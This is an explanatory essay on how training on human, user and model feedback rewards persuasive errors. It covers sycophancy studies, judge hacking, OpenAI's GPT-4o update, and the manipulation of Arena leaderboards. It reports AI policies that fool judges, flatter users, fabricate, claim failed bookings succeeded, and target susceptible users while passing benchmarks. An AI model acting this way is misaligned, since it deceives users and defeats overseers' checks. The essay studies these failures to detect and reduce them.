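Other objections concern how far the result extends. Three minutes is short, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent no longer on a pair of texts, and Wen and colleagues put a typical visit to a public voting site at perhaps one minute. Wrong answers to the tasks can look right, so the tasks are a poor guide to short summaries but a better one to long reports. The models date from 2023, and the repaired experiment suggests that a current model would solve many of these problems honestly. But developers will give such a model harder problems, and the raters won't have improved. Chandna and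 colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They say it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback, most famously OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Newer experiments mostly replace the people with models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write fluent solutions to school arithmetic problems. The strongest judge model accepted one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Once training had levelled off, that judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the weaker judges accepted at least three-quarters. A person could catch the error in that sum in seconds, so the policy was exploiting the judge and would not have misled people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) comes closer to Wen's subject by training a small model to play a prosecutor and convince a simulated judge.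 Plain reinforcement learning often increased fabrication and misrepresentation. Penalties for such tactics suppressed many of them, and the model could still persuade.

### Do people reward agreement?

*Sycophancy*, agreeing with users who ought to be corrected, is an obvious way to win approval from people who are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

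The researchers then tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look things up also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so those who chose the endorsement weren't simply enjoying being agreed with. However, the researchers had picked each endorsing reply from 4,096 attempts by a model told to agree with the user, so the experiment shows that such replies can win but not how often ordinary training produces them.

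Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy under best-of-n sampling, but some forms increased during reinforcement learning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how both can happen. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy agrees with the user more often than the reference model does exactly when the average of exp(r/β), where r is the reward, is higher over the reference model's agreeing answers to a prompt than over its correcting answers.

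Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers agree with a mistaken user. One in ten of these is very well written and scores 3, the rest score 0, and every correction scores 0.5. Corrections have the higher average score, and training with β = 5 slightly lowers the share of agreeing answers, to 19.7%, but training with β = 0.5 raises it to 79%. A developer who compared only average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

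Shapira and colleagues measured this tilt in public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so its overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. They derive a correction that holds agreement at the reference model's level by subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of agreeing answers whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The correction requires a program that detects agreement reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

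The largest recent test finds a weaker preference for agreement than the usual explanation of sycophancy requires. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how far answers validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three sets. Much of the gap came from cases where it isn't a fault to reward agreement because the user was right, such as when they made a valid factual claim.

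The exceptions matter more for training. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So who the judges are and what the developer asks them affect whether the data reward flattery. Even if the data reward agreement only when it is appropriate, a reward model trained on them could learn to reward agreement in general.

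Human preferences can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models without any post-training (the stages after pretraining) rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version they tested did. Post-training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a model became more sycophantic after training on pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally, so deleting overtly flattering examples would not have helped. These results also don't show that the answers fooled anyone. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research on sycophancy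 for not testing how people perceive the answers.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters prefer answers that agree with the user more often when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they then share the user's misconception. Nobody has tested this, but having someone else judge the answers is an easy precaution. However, another rater may not know what the user wanted.

### Checks that can catch a persuasive error

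Tasks with known answers give the most direct check, because they let an evaluator separately measure how often raters accept wrong answers. The evaluator can mix wrong answers from the reference model and the trained policy with correct ones, then count how many wrong ones raters accept from each. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 wrong answers per model, or 190 judgments per model if half the answers are correct. A rise is a warning about similar tasks without known answers, though the policy may behave differently on them.

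There is less evidence than one might expect that giving raters more time and expertise helps. Wen and colleagues didn't vary time or expertise. The raters whose verdicts trained their task-specific reward model had no time limit, but that didn't protect the policy, presumably because the reward model wasn't given the passage. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), paid reviewers with Python experience spent a median of 50 minutes on a program and still missed many bugs inserted for the study, sometimes because they didn't know the subject. Experts are also scarce, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with expert annotations, reports that models sometimes outperformed human experts, particularly on a set of adversarial medical questions.

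Models can help raters find these errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who could read a model's criticisms of an answer found more flaws than raters working alone, and most of the flaws they reported came from those criticisms. OpenAI's CriticGPT, the model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, caught many more of the bugs inserted for the test than paid reviewers did. But a critic may do worse on errors that remain after a model has been trained for human approval, and Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assisted evaluation don't test on misleading errors. A better test would use wrong outputs from the trained policy.

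Assistance from a model does not always improve human judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers with various kinds of model assistance. The assisted groups had no overall advantage. The model was already very accurate, so people had little to add, and earlier successes had often involved weaker models or advisers assigned to argue the wrong side half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests dividing the work between people and models. When a model checked facts with high confidence, it was more accurate than any of the human ratings, but people did better on the cases where its confidence was low. An evaluator could send only those cases to people. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and the evaluator would need to check that again on text from a trained policy, because such text may have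 become convincing to models too.

Detecting bad outputs by looking inside the policy has not worked so far. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained policy.

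## Ratings from users and votes on public leaderboards

A company whose chatbot is already in use gets judgments of its answers without hiring anyone. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and visitors to public voting sites choose between answers. Users know what they wanted from an answer, but they may favor one that repeats their mistakes. The judgments keep arriving, so a company can easily use them to train a model, decide whether to release it, and advertise it afterwards.

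### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on its own focus on short-term feedback.

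A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came about. OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

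A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. Raising their weight to 30% still leaves it ahead, by 0.68 to 0.62. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Reinforcement learning then favours flattery, although neither change would have had this effect alone.

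OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

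The A/B test could not have corrected the training signal because it relied on the same kind of judgment. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. New users would like flattery as much as earlier ones had, so approval was likely to rise whether the answers had become more useful or only more pleasing. The offline evaluations missed the problem because they covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat performance, where a model could become more sycophantic without losing points.

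Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and their evidence was vague. A company that blocked every release when a tester found the tone odd would release very little, so the decision to launch may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early.

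These posts are OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published how it weighted the reward signals, or an experiment that removes the clicks and keeps the other changes. The clicks probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

OpenAI also said it would put more weight on long-term satisfaction. This would help when people regret an answer a week later, but not when they come to depend on a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear, because they may stay satisfied for a long time.

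### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated how far training on user feedback could go wrong. Repeatedly deploying a model that might learn to encourage drug use would have been expensive and ethically questionable, so they simulated the users. In most of the experiments, Llama 3 8B played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The model they trained on these ratings was another copy of Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely.

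The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or violence, and wants encouragement. In the second, a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. In the third, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, a user asks about politics in a way that reveals their own opinion.

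Ordinary DPO trains on pairs of answers, but each click rates a single answer, so the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead. KTO raises the probability of answers labelled good and lowers that of answers labelled bad. In each round, the policy talked to simulated users. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the policy on both groups, and repeated the process with the new policy.

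Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The policy told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan. When a booking failed, it learned to claim success, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The policy could read notes about each user, including character traits, like the notes in a chatbot's memory. It learned to encourage the users who would reward it while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

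The average rating explains why. Let p be the probability that a user rewards harmful encouragement, g the rating points that encouragement gains with such a user, and c the points that it loses with anyone else. Encouragement raises the expected rating only if

p g > (1 − p) c

If g and c are equal, the policy gains by encouraging a user only when p exceeds one half. Encouraging everybody is a bad strategy when p is 2%, so training discourages it. But if something in the notes raises p above one half for a particular user, the policy gains by encouraging that user.

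A policy can also use a clue that doesn't describe a weakness. In one version, the two groups of users differed only in their favourite colour, and the policy learned to encourage those who liked red. In another, the policy had no information about users beforehand and had to identify the susceptible ones from the conversation. It behaved harmfully toward 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others. Hired raters are better protected against this, because a policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

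Targeted harm is hard to find. If one conversation in twenty resembles therapy and the policy misbehaves with 2% of the people in those conversations, then only one conversation in a thousand goes wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one that did. Public benchmarks didn't reveal it either, because when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained policy had the same sycophancy and toxicity scores as the original model.

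Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added safety-training examples to each round, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved benchmark scores, so the policy looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the policy went from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them.

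The experiment can't show how often real users would cause such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and their booking tool failed far more often than a real one would. The 2% is a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The experiment does show that a simple training method can find a small group of exploitable users without anyone intending it. OpenAI reported no such targeting in the GPT-4o update, although it had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse.

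### How votes become a ranking

Companies can also optimise for votes without training on them. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie.

Arena can't simply rank models by their win rates, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns comparisons into reward-model scores, but gives one score to each language model instead of one to each text. On the usual scale for such ratings, the probability that model A beats model B is

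P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 17 points to 52.4%. A model that wins 64% of its votes against an opponent with 1,100 points therefore gets about 1,200. A model that wins only half of its votes against an opponent with 1,300 points gets 1,300 and ranks higher.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as other models connect them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out that this works only if the conditions stay the same. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model removed from the site early was scored on a different mix of prompts from later models. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed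 only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. The researchers didn't measure how much this affected the real ranking.

### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models. A company could test several versions, see their scores privately, and release only the one it liked best.

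Singh and colleagues collected votes from January to March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

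They then tested the site themselves by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places without having a better model. But each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and chance alone would separate two such scores by about 12 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions, though the margins of error were again large.

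How much a company gains by testing many versions is disputed. The paper gives two figures from its simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. In its reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the paper's simulation draws scores from a normal distribution, so the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose.

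Arena's figure is about right for identical versions. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high by luck. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 22 points too high. But companies usually test versions that differ. The paper's simulation assumed that some versions do better with voters than others, and collecting more votes doesn't remove those differences.

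The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. Arena said it had published its rules in March 2024, that any company could submit as many models as the site could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the clause on anonymous testing that April, so that part was public. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that companies may test multiple versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

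In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this doesn't address the problem, because a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

### How selection optimises a vote

Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model, with 1,000 votes on each. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 11 points. Differences in answer quality add variation with a standard deviation of 9 points, and differences in how much voters like the style add variation with a standard deviation of 12. If these three sources of variation are independent and normally distributed, the winner will score about 37 points above the average version.

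| Source of the winner's lead | When the company chooses | After many new votes |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 13 | 0 |
| Style | 15 | 15 |
| Better answers | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 37 | 24 |

New votes remove the luck, as Arena says, but not the 15 points for style, because new voters like the same style. The company has found a model that people do prefer, but mostly for reasons other than better answers. Style control would remove some of those 15 points from the ranking.

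The company in this example doesn't use votes in a training loss, and it could have trained every version on examples written by experts. Choosing the winner still moves its product towards what voters like. If it builds the next 27 versions from that winner, the choice begins to work like a slow form of training. The pressure is weaker than in reinforcement learning, but it can continue for years, and a company that never trains on votes may not think of itself as optimising for them.

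In its reply, Arena defends the practice by arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That is a fair defence for a company whose customers have similar preferences to Arena's voters, but it is weaker for one that sells medical or legal advice, because readers may not notice when a well-presented answer is wrong.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. A version of it ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. That version, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the model that people could download.

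The operators then published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, the operators said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it tries out many versions and this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models at the time.

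The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the operators added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Luck in a few thousand votes is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places. The experimental model's rank may have been accurate, since people did prefer its answers, but it was a mistake to treat that rank as information about a model that wrote differently. The drop also doesn't prove that the experimental model was better only in style, because nobody outside Meta knows what else differed between the two versions.

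It is also unknown whether the experimental model was one of the 27 that Singh and colleagues counted, or whether Meta trained it on votes from the site. Either selection or training could have produced the model's habits.

### Training on leaderboard data

A company that tests models on Arena also receives the prompts that people type. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one model on the site and 19.4% with three. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data.

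Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "open". Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything needed to build them, and another 29.7% for those whose developers publish only the parameters. Together these come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Old prompts help developers prepare for a site where anyone can ask anything, because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Such a site is still harder to prepare for than a fixed test.

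To measure the effect of training on such data, the researchers trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on the same amount of data, with a different share from Arena for each copy. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

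| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena replied that the result was not evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models and could be lower for a model trained on data from the site. The gain in win rate under human votes is therefore unknown, though it is unlikely to be zero.

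The paper interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. But a model can get better at answering chat prompts without getting better at multiple-choice questions. To tell overfitting from a general improvement in chat, the researchers would have needed people to judge answers to prompts from another source, such as a company's customer service. If the gain had disappeared on those prompts, the case for overfitting would be much stronger.

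### The rules in late 2026

As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets companies test as many versions of an unreleased model as the site can handle. Arena shares the results privately, and a company may withdraw a model before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish a limit, for example three versions at a time, and to ban hiding scores, but Arena has done neither.

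Other rules have become stricter. A listed model needs at least 1,000 votes, and if it collected them before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena set that threshold at 2,000 new votes when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, but the current rules give no number. The preliminary mark addresses luck in the selection, but not differences in style between versions.

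The rule most relevant to the Llama 4 case covers models that debut publicly on Arena shortly before their general release. The company must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, the company can't stop the test. Retired models now appear on a public list, which addresses one of the paper's complaints.

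Arena keeps changing its rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed a company to choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation) for a public model, but the October version no longer mentions this. Arena still gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models, so a company can use the same test to choose a model and to gather training data.

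### What user judgments are good for

Users' judgments concern the questions people actually ask, which gives them one advantage for reporting that hired raters can't match. A company that wants to know whether its customers prefer a new model should ask a random sample of them and report the answer as a preference at the moment of reading. A buyer can use a public ranking to make a shortlist. Before relying on it, the buyer should check that the listed version is the one on sale and that its score is no longer preliminary, then compare the leading candidates on their own prompts. A 17-point lead means winning about 52 votes in 100, which may matter less to the buyer than price.

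Bad ratings are more useful than good ones for choosing between versions of a model. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was useful, pleasant or convincingly false. A company can reasonably stop a release because users dislike the model, but before releasing one it should also have evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a test of whether the model corrects people who are wrong. This is especially important if clicks were part of the reward used in training.

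Training on users' approval carries the most risk, but developers can still use the clicks to choose which answers to examine. A company can send answers with a thumbs-down to raters who have time to check them, and train on the raters' verdicts instead. Sometimes it can also check answers against a record of what happened. The simulated users in the booking experiment couldn't see that a booking had failed, but a real company could see the failure in its server log and penalise any answer that claimed success. Conversations about a user's health or private life usually have no such record. Developers who train on ratings of those conversations should read a sample of the highest-rated ones, and look separately at users whose stored memories suggest that they are easily influenced.
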